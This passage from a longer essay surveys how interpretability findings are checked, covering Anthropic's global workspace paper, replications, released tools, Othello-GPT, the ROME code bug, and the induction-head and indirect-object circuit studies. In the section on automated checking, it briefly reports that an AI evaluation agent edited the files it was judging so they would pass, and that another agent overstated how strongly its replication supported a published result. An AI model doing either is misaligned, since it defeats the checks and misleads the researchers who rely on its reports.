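Anthropic used the format again in July 2026 for a much larger claim. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), argues that language models have something similar in function to the "global workspace" of a theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately and without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. On the day of release, Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reported that the company had found a small internal workspace in its model Claude.

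Their evidence depends on a new tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which lists words that a model is in a position to say. It works in four steps:

1. Take the model's activity at one layer and one word of a text. Calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change the activity in the final layer, at that word and at all later ones. The resulting table of derivatives is a Jacobian.
2. Average these tables over many positions in a thousand texts. This leaves one table per layer, J. In a single text, the model's general readiness to say a word is mixed up with whatever it is doing with that word there, and averaging isolates the general part.
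3. To read some new activity, multiply it by J. This estimates what the activity contributes, on average, to the final layer.
4. Apply the model's own last step, which turns final-layer activity into a score for every token in its vocabulary. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats activity from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer. It works well in late layers but poorly in early ones.

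The lens gives each token a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

### Claims about the workspace

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers asked it to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered. They swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, and the model answered "Rugby". This result mainly confirms that the lens does what its designers intended, since they chose the directions for their influence on words.

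More surprisingly, the lens shows steps that do not appear in the model's output. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model outputs 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping this middle step from spider to ant changes the output to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, swapping the middle step produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

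The team then tested whether the swap depended on J-space or would work with any direction for "spider". They found directions for the middle step without the lens, by averaging activity over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each direction into a part inside J-space, typically 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the part inside J-space redirected the answer on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder redirected it on 28 per cent, and on 6 per cent when they also stopped the concept from re-entering J-space.

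A further claim is that models need J-space for some tasks and not for others. The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and swapped Spanish for French in its J-space. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each word. The most extensive version of this test reduced performance on two-step reasoning almost to zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working. Anthropic's summary, that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", is broader than these results.

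The last main claim is that the model's layers form three blocks, which the researchers saw when they compared the arrangement of the lens directions at every pair of layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the readout is mostly noise. A long middle block holds abstract concepts, and the researchers identify it with the workspace. In a short final block, the lens mostly shows the next word. They add that the change between blocks is more gradual in some models, and that the blocks look sharper than they are because the chart includes only some of the layers.

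Outsiders could not test any of this on Claude itself, but they could try the lens on open-weight models because Anthropic released code for it. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, also offered a demonstration on the open model Qwen and added ten more models within days.

### The invited commentators

Anthropic also published three invited commentaries in one file, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, wrote the first. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research.

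Dehaene and Naccache also corresponded with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026, while the article was still changing, partly in response to their questions. In their first draft, they objected that the team had not shown ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way a stimulus enters awareness in the brain, and suggested presenting stimuli of graded strength. The published article includes an experiment in which the researchers replaced a country's name with a numerical blend of two countries and varied the proportions. The model's activity followed the blend smoothly in early layers, but settled on one country or the other from a little over a third of the way through the model. Dehaene and Naccache marked the passages they added about such later results. They also disclose that Dehaene used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft.

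This exchange improved the article because it led to a test that could have contradicted the theory. But the two neuroscientists' comments are weak evidence about the result, because they helped shape the experiments, had a theory at stake and ran none of the experiments themselves.

The second commentary is by Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, mostly from Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could have moral status. They separate three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning, and they consider the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form one connected stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters and what it affects. They find the evidence for this suggestive but not conclusive. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace as the theory describes it,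 which would also require separate specialised modules. Gurnee and colleagues agree that they have not shown those. Butlin and colleagues also point out that the lens selects directions with large effects on the model's output, so the selection itself could explain any finding that J-space directions are unusually influential.

### Nanda's replication

Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary and also posted it separately as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Anthropic had sent him a draft in advance. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, from 25 texts of 128 tokens each. A coding agent did this fairly well using only the article. Nanda says he replicated the core claims, but the individual results are mixed.

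| Test on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to keep a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Similarity between layers | Blocks visible but less clean, four or five bands in all |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated, both by reading and by swapping |
| Typing errors | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success because his data allowed only one right answer |
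| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

The result on factual questions has two possible explanations. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might first work out "France" and then look up its capital. Or it might add a general direction for Frenchness to one for "capital city" and arrive at Paris without any middle step. Swapping France would then change the answer only because it also swaps part of the representation of Paris. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. Nanda accepts this as evidence against the second explanation, but his own results on Qwen do not rule it out. He suspects that his questions were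 too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are related. He attributes the failures on rhyme and arithmetic to possible mistakes of his own or to a weaker model.

These explanations are plausible, but Nanda had not tested them. They also concern the most important experiments, the swaps of unspoken middle steps. Nanda considers these the most convincing evidence in the Claude results and finds the arithmetic especially persuasive, but this part of the evidence was weakest on Qwen. The replication therefore supports the usefulness of the lens better than it supports the claim that models reason through J-space.

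Nanda already suspected that models had some kind of working memory, so he did not need much persuading. He is not convinced of all the details about the structure of J-space, and he declines to judge the comparison with the brain. He expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and he would use it more to suggest explanations for a model's odd behaviour than to confirm them.

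Like McGrath, he also found something new. The lens for Qwen showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. He calls the finding preliminary because he chose the prompts by hand and because removing the tokens' directions, rather than steering against them, had little effect.

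### Hoel's objection and the uninvited tests

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who was not among the commentators, argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026) that the conclusion is built into the method. The lens finds activity that tends to come out as words. The researchers then show that this activity can be reported and affects later processing, and call it a workspace. Hoel thinks no result could have counted against their claim, because the theory's predictions and the evidence for them both come from reportability. He also notes that they admit the much simpler logit lens captures "much of the workspace-like structure".

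The objection works well against the experiments on verbal report but less well against the spider example. A direction selected because it makes the model say "spider" should make it say "spider", but that doesn't imply that replacing it with "ant" will change the answer from 8 to 6. The Spanish passage is even harder for Hoel to explain. If J-space directions were just the ones that most affect the output, swapping in French should have affected the continuation at least as much as the answers to questions.

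Hoel accepts that one part of the claim, the division of layers into three blocks, could have turned out false, because the researchers compute J separately for each layer and nothing in the method forces that division. But he reproduces a chart comparing layers in a range of open models, which shows no sharp three-part structure. Someone at the company Prime Intellect made the chart, apparently with Anthropic's released code. Hoel warns that the analysis is early, is not an exact replication and is not his own. Still, Nanda's less tidy bands on Qwen and the remark by Gurnee and colleagues about gradual transitions also suggest that the divisions are not always sharp. Gurnee and colleagues also concede that they drew the boundary between the workspace and the final block "somewhat post-hoc". The sharp blocks are best treated as a finding about Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues do not appear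 to have answered Hoel publicly.

*JLence*, an uninvited replication on GitHub, rebuilt the lens from a blog post's description of the method and applied it to four small models from the Qwen and Gemma families. It reproduced five of six findings, including the France-to-China swap, which changed capital, language, continent and currency together. It did not reproduce the division between tasks that need J-space and tasks that do not. On the largest model, with nine billion parameters, swapping Spanish for French also turned the continuation into French. Removing J-space directions from this model reduced multi-step reasoning by 36 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for random directions. The project's explanation is that the effect needs a much larger model and the original, more elaborate procedure. Until someone tests that explanation, the best answer to Hoel depends on models whose internals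 only Anthropic can examine.

Pranav Viswanath got more favourable results from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. He injected concepts into it and found that it could report the part inside J-space but not the rest. Its ability to report grew smoothly as he enlarged the J-space part, with no sharp boundary to the workspace. A reader who replied to Nanda's post tested whether the lens could detect a model using hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method that only counts words, a smaller improvement than the reader had set as the target in advance.

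Theoretical work has also proposed refinements to the lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that a few pairs of positions in a text account for most of the magnitude of the derivatives that the lens averages, and proposes discarding the other pairs as noise.

### Invited witnesses and peer review

In ordinary peer review, an editor chooses the referees, who are usually anonymous and can stop a paper from being published. Readers rarely see their reports. Anthropic's commentators signed their reports, which anyone can read, but could not block publication. Referees rarely repeat experiments, while some of the commentators did experimental work that few journals would ask of a referee.

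For *Toy Models of Superposition*, the published comments and replications were probably a better check than peer review. A referee could easily have missed a bug that five new implementations would expose, and McGrath found an extra phase by working through the problem again. The global workspace paper was harder to check because no commentator could run experiments on Claude. Nanda's work on Qwen tested only whether the findings generalised, so his failures there do not refute the original interpretation.

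Anthropic chose who commented, as Boyle chose the witnesses to his experiments. Readers do not know who declined, or whether anyone tried to replicate the results, failed and did not report it. This hardly matters for the toy networks, because anyone who doubts the result can train one. It matters more for a long article about a closed model, although Anthropic did publish the failures Nanda reported, which suggests it was not seeking only praise.

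The choice of contributors also affects which objections appear. Dehaene and Naccache stood to gain support for their theory, Butlin's group had called for research of this kind, and Nanda already believed something like the main finding. An editor who wanted a hostile referee could easily have found Hoel, who had argued in print since 2021 that a workspace theory reduced to reportability is empty.

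## Released code, notebooks and hosted tools

Authors who release their code and model let anyone check the work, including people they would never have invited to comment. With a notebook for the Mary and John experiment, for example, a reader can add a third person to the sentence or remove different heads and see within minutes whether the result changes. With only a written report, the reader would have to write the code or email the authors.

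A released checkpoint (the file of a trained model's parameters) matters as much as the code, because training a new model from the same recipe produces a different network.

Few people use released code, notebooks or hosted tools, as Distill found with its notebooks. But one person who finds a mistake can tell everyone else, so a release can protect readers who never run anything.

### The shared tools

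Most researchers no longer write this kind of code from scratch. TransformerLens, a free software library, loads a language model and lets the user save, edit or replace any of the model's internal activity. It works with over 9,000 models from more than 50 families. Its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* runs on Google's computers through the Colab notebook service, so a beginner needs only a browser. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) makes a similar library, nnsight, and runs a computing cluster for people who lack the hardware to study large models.

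In May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a library that draws attribution graphs for open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Users can draw a graph for any prompt and test it by changing feature values. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that earlier open-source tools of this kind stopped at models with 2 billion parameters, while theirs handles 14 billion. The library treats the model's attention as fixed, the same limitation that made "National" look unimportant in Anthropic's acronym example. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs that include attention, for one small Qwen model.

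The website Neuronpedia requires no programming. It holds over five terabytes of data, including 8.6 million neurons from nine models. One of its collections is Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders and transcoders from Google DeepMind. It has over 64 million features for ten models, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). Each feature has a page showing the texts that activate it most. Visitors can also enter their own text, which could reveal, for example, that a supposed clock feature also responds to plates.

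Neuronpedia may host work that nobody has checked. When the site put up a visualiser for a small OpenAI model, Lin and colleagues warned that the work was "not yet fully validated". Language models write many of the feature labels, and other language models often score them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that these scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the scoring, and are not stable properties of the features.

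Courses use the same tools. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has students rediscover the circuit behind the Mary and John sentences. They work on the original model, with much of the code and the solutions provided, so their successes are closer to reproductions than to replications. Zach Goldfine, who was working through the course, built scripts that let a coding agent repeat a published study on other models. He used them to produce a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, using six small open models.

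### Othello-GPT

Another ARENA exercise uses Othello-GPT, which is probably the best example of what a release can do. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "C5", with no board or rules. On new games, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation could not explain this, because when the researchers left out of the training data every game that started with one of the four possible opening moves, chosen in advance, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

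The researchers then tested whether the model's activity contained the board position by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, small networks with a hidden layer, got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong on the trained model and about 26 per cent on the untrained one.

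Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by adjusting its activity until the nonlinear probe's output matched a board with one square changed. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the changed board. They concluded that the model had a "nonlinear internal representation" of the board, and released their code and the trained model.

In a comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nanda describes finding a linear probe that worked after all. He did the core work in about twenty hours. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports the full study. Martin Wattenberg also co-wrote the first paper, so the two teams were not fully independent.

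Nanda's labels, "mine" and "yours", worked because the model predicts moves for both players in turn. Suppose it stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc is then stored as +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Over a whole game, "black" has no fixed direction, so a linear probe can recover very little about it. A nonlinear probe can combine the sign with whose turn it is to identify black discs. With Nanda's labels, a linear probe did slightly better than the nonlinear probe had with "black" and "white".

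| Method | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess each square's most common state at that point in the game | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The new directions could also be used to edit the model's internal board. Adding the "mine" direction for a square was enough to make the model choose its next move as if the disc there had been flipped. After such an edit, the model made an average of 0.10 errors per position about which moves were legal on the changed board, compared with 0.12 using Li's more elaborate method and 2.72 with no edit.

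The claim that the model works out the board and uses it therefore still holds, and the evidence for it is better because a simpler tool now gives the same result. The finding that linear probes for black and white do badly also holds, but the inference that the board has no simple linear form was wrong. Nanda and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the earlier paper, which is true of its measurements but less true of its abstract.

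They also found a limit to the surviving claim. In the second half of a game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finishes representing the board, so it may have a shortcut for nearly full boards. Even then, editing this representation changed the predicted moves, so the model was still using it.

The release mattered because it let Nanda examine the same network as Li. If he had trained his own and found a linear representation of the board, anyone could have replied that the two networks differed, much as Boyle and Huygens blamed each other's air pumps. Nanda then released a TransformerLens version of the model with a Colab notebook. Li's code repository, *Othello World*, links to both and to a tool built from them for inspecting neurons.

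Other researchers have since trained their own models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports a linear representation of the board that affects the model's moves, starting about halfway through the layers. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven kinds of language model and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with accuracies of up to 99 per cent.

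A reader with the code could probably resolve one small discrepancy in an afternoon. Li's linear probes classified 71 to 73 per cent of squares correctly on an untrained network. Nanda and colleagues report only 34 to 37 per cent for what they describe in the same way, which is far worse than guessing the most common state. They may have trained or scored that probe differently. The discrepancy does not affect the main result, because 99.6 per cent is far above either figure.

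### Mistakes in shared code

Released code can also spread a mistake. A well-documented case concerns ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 for changing a single fact in a language model. Researchers use it both to update models and to study where they store facts. ROME treats one of the model's weight matrices, W, as a kind of dictionary. A list of numbers k, the key, stands for a phrase such as "The president of the USA is", and multiplying it by W gives another list that stands for the answer. To replace this answer with a new one, v, ROME adds the following to W:

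Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives. The division makes the edited matrix give exactly v when multiplied by k. To make the edit work in different contexts, k is an average over several copies of the phrase with random text in front.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME* that the released code did not follow this equation. It used the averaged key in some places and the key for the bare phrase in others, and the denominator contained one of each. The denominator is always positive when its two keys are the same, but it can come close to zero when they differ, which makes the change to the model enormous. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* separately traced the problem to the same inconsistency and found that it usually occurred when the subject of the fact was the first word of the prompt.

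By then three papers, the first of them by Gupta's own group, had reported that a single ROME edit could wreck a model, leaving it repeating one word. These collapses came from a bug in the code, although agreement among three teams would normally be good evidence about a method. Gupta and colleagues fixed the bug and made 5,000 edits in a row to a model with 6 billion parameters. The overall score for the edits was 80.2, up from 57.5 before the fix. The sudden collapses stopped, although the model still got gradually worse. When they tested each edit separately, the fix raised the score only from 89.3 to 92.2. The original paper had tested edits separately too, which made the bug easy to miss.

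An error in a general library could affect many more papers. TransformerLens has had its own implementations of the models it loads, and if one is slightly wrong, everyone who uses it studies a slightly different network from the one they name. Version 2.8.1 corrected a constant used to track word positions in Llama 3.1 models, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. The notes for version 2.2.0, in a copy kept by the software security company Safety CLI, say that it "greatly improves model accuracy across the board" and urge everyone to update. It is unclear whether these errors changed any published finding. If a paper does not give the library version, readers cannot tell whether these errors could have affected it. One easy precaution is to run the analysis with two libraries. Hanna and colleagues built circuit-tracer to work with either TransformerLens or nnsight, so its users can do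 this for any model that both support.

### Automated checking

Gupta and colleagues found the ROME bug by comparing the code with the equation in the paper. Reviewers seldom have time for this, and the need for it is growing because AI agents can now produce interpretability studies by themselves. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) argues that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents' work.

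*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a program Tan's group built to help. It uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work through a checklist of 23 yes-or-no items, such as whether the code runs and whether the conclusions follow from the results. One agent repeats the experiments without access to the report, so it cannot copy the numbers, and another compares the new results with the original ones. Other agents test whether the findings hold on new data or a new model.

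The team tested the program on 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, ten by attempting to replicate published work and ten by exploring open questions, and people had written the rest. Three of the researchers judged the same projects by the same checklist, with one person per project. The program agreed with them on 89.3 per cent of judgements about coherence, 80.6 per cent about reproducibility and 81.1 per cent about generalisability. When it could not see or run the code, average agreement fell to about 45 per cent.

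The human judges found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. Some of the extra ones were important. In one project, an agent had measured how well its circuit matched the model on only the first 20 examples, without saying so. It reported a correlation of 0.66, but the correlation on the full data was 0.72. The 51 are not a count of errors in scientific results, though, because many of the disagreements were about whether repeated blocks of code counted as redundant. The program also failed a project on an item if any one of three runs did, which makes false alarms more likely.

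The program also missed errors. One report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 across a whole set of tasks, and only a human noticed that the figure came from the translation task alone. Despite instructions not to edit the files it was judging, MechEvalAgent sometimes changed them in early trials so that they would pass. The team then restricted its access to the files.

### Why matching a published result is a weak test

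In one of the 30 projects, an AI agent tried to replicate the circuit behind the Mary and John sentences. It reported that its results "strongly" supported the published account. But in its own measurements, the circuit working alone kept −4.2 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, so it slightly preferred the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the answer from its training data.

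In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a research agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that people had already explained. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments such as activation patching, and described what the component did, using about 14 tool calls. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an answer in one go did about as well. The scoring was not based on how either system reached its answers, and for one circuit GPT-5 had only two published descriptions to choose from.

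One reason to distrust the scores was that Claude might have been remembering the answers. When the researchers asked it about the Mary and John circuit without letting it run anything, it listed the heads by number and gave their functions. This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during the experiments that it recognised the task, and it mostly used different terms from the original paper. To see how far it relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. This suggests that Claude was using the evidence at least in part, though its accuracy could have held up until then because it remembered the answers or because it could find the pattern despite the noise.

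Claude could also guess at a published circuit. One task has prompts such as "The apple is in box C, the cat is in box D", followed by a question about what a box contains. There are only so many sensible ways to do this task. Claude did not appear to know the published circuit, but it suggested a similar series of steps without running any experiments.

The published answers were also sometimes wrong, so an agent could lose marks for a more accurate description. An earlier study had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not show this consistently. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time.

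Haklay and colleagues propose a test, which they call a proof of concept, that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so an agent that has sorted the heads well should have put interchangeable heads in the same group. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five of the circuits, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged close to zero on most of these circuits. The test checks only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly but described their job wrongly would score the same as one that also described it correctly.

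## Repeating a finding in other models and training runs

Recovering the published heads in GPT-2 small confirms a fact about one set of trained parameters. Most readers want to know how language models work in general, and the finding helps with that only if it also holds in models of other sizes, at other stages of training, or after training from another random seed (the number that sets a network's starting parameters). Researchers seldom check this. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single checkpoint. Induction heads and the circuit for the Mary and John sentences, both subjects of well-known papers from 2022, are exceptions.

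### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose "Professor Okafor" appears in a story and "Professor" appears again later. An earlier head has stored, at each word, which word came before it. The induction head uses this information to attend to "Okafor", the word that followed "Professor" the first time, and raises its score as the next word. This works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore test for induction heads with a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. A head passes if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to output that token.

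Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) claimed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads form in language models of every size above one layer. They also made the much larger claim that these heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change to the parameters. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

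They studied 34 models during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. Early in training, induction heads formed within a short period, and most of the improvement on their measure came in the same period. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement moved too. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They graded this evidence themselves. (MLPs are blocks of ordinary neurons that most language models have between their attention layers.)

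| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The abstract calls the evidence for the larger claim "preliminary and indirect". Some of that caution was later lost. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes a prevailing view that induction heads are the key mechanism for learning from examples in a prompt. Latour and Woolgar described this loss of qualifications.

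The claim that induction heads exist has held up very well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) looked for them in eight small open models and found a strong one in each, with scores from 0.87 to 0.98 on the repeated-sequence test, where a random head would score about 0.01. Their importance varied more across models. Ablating the top induction head clearly reduced copying in three models but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family, and ablating the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage. Removing a single head is a limited test, since other heads in the model may do the same job.

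Yin and Steinhardt tested the larger claim in twelve models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used few-shot tasks, in which the model has to continue a series of examples, as in "hot: cold, big: small, fast:". The model cannot copy the answer, "slow", because it isn't in the prompt. A rival explanation is that the model relies on function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. To find these heads, researchers record a head's average output on good prompts, then insert it when the model runs on prompts whose examples are useless because the answers have been shuffled. If this makes the right answer more likely, the head carries information about the task.

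Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the twelve models, the top 2 per cent of each kind did not overlap. But function-vector heads tend to score fairly high as induction heads, so a researcher who ablates many induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and ablated function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing the induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

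The result was reversed on the 2022 measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In most of the larger models, ablating induction heads affected this gap more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank with scale. So the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Olsson and colleagues had said that researchers used "in-context learning" for two different things, and they had chosen the loss measure because it was more general. The mistake was to apply their conclusion to few-shot tasks in large models.

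Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training and saw that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. They conjectured that induction was a stepping stone, and suggested removing induction heads during training to test this. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model but left out of the loss any token that it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier identical pair of tokens, which excluded 31.7 per cent of the training tokens. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than that of a normally trained model. A control model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random copied almost perfectly, so leaving out tokens was not enough to cause the difference.

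The model that copied badly still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that required new answers, it scored 19.5 per cent, while the normal model scored 20.6 per cent. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1 per cent and the normal model scored 15.1 per cent. This is evidence against the stepping-stone conjecture but does not rule it out, because the model still developed some weak induction heads. The main results also come from only one random seed.

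A model's architecture and training can matter as well as its size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with one grown during training by duplicating its layers and one that ran the same block of layers twice. Ablating induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in these two than in the ordinary model, although function-vector heads remained important. The presence of induction heads therefore doesn't show how much a model relies on them, which depends partly on how its developers built it.

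### The circuit for Mary and John

The indirect-object circuit, as researchers call the explanation of the Mary and John sentences, comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
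| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | Produce the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Use the signal to turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge |
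| Backup name movers | Take over when researchers ablate the name movers |

Induction heads have a function here that their discoverers had not described. They signal where the repeated name is instead of copying the word that followed it. The backup heads were also unexpected. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over.

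They measured this preference as the difference between the model's scores for the two names. For a whole model M and a circuit C, with averages over many sentences, the share that the circuit preserves is:

faithfulness = 100 × (C's score for Mary − C's score for John) / (M's score for Mary − M's score for John)

The whole model's average difference was 3.56. To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average difference was then about 3.10, or 87 per cent of the whole model's.

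A high score does not show that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's preference score of 3.56. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. The drops matched when they removed a random set of heads or a whole class. But a search for the most damaging sets found some where the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original preference. Other parts of the model can evidently do the task, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit fails this test.

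The circuit explanation did better on a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, a second mention of Mary, the correct answer, should cause more errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted before the last sentence, the model gave John a higher probability than Mary 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

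The 87 per cent has become a standard figure, and it is less solid than it looks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit in the same model while varying the method of ablation:

- Ablating connections between components, where Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, raised the score substantially.
- Replacing a head's output with its output on one other sentence, and not with an average, lowered it.
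- Ablating at every word, including the words where the circuit's heads do their work, lowered it too.
- Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging the percentages raised it.

Some combinations gave scores below 0 per cent, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The combination that best matches the original hypothesis gave a median well above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit's output favoured Mary more strongly than the whole model's did. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent.

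The choice of ablation matters because it partly determines what the circuit has to do. Replacing outputs with their average over sentences about people keeps whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. Setting the outputs to zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also work out that a name is needed. Miller and colleagues confirmed the point in tiny networks built from known programs. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit in these networks, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the search.

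The AI agent that got a negative score when it tried to replicate this circuit may have run into the same problem, so that score alone is not good evidence against Wang and colleagues' finding.

### Other sizes and stages of training

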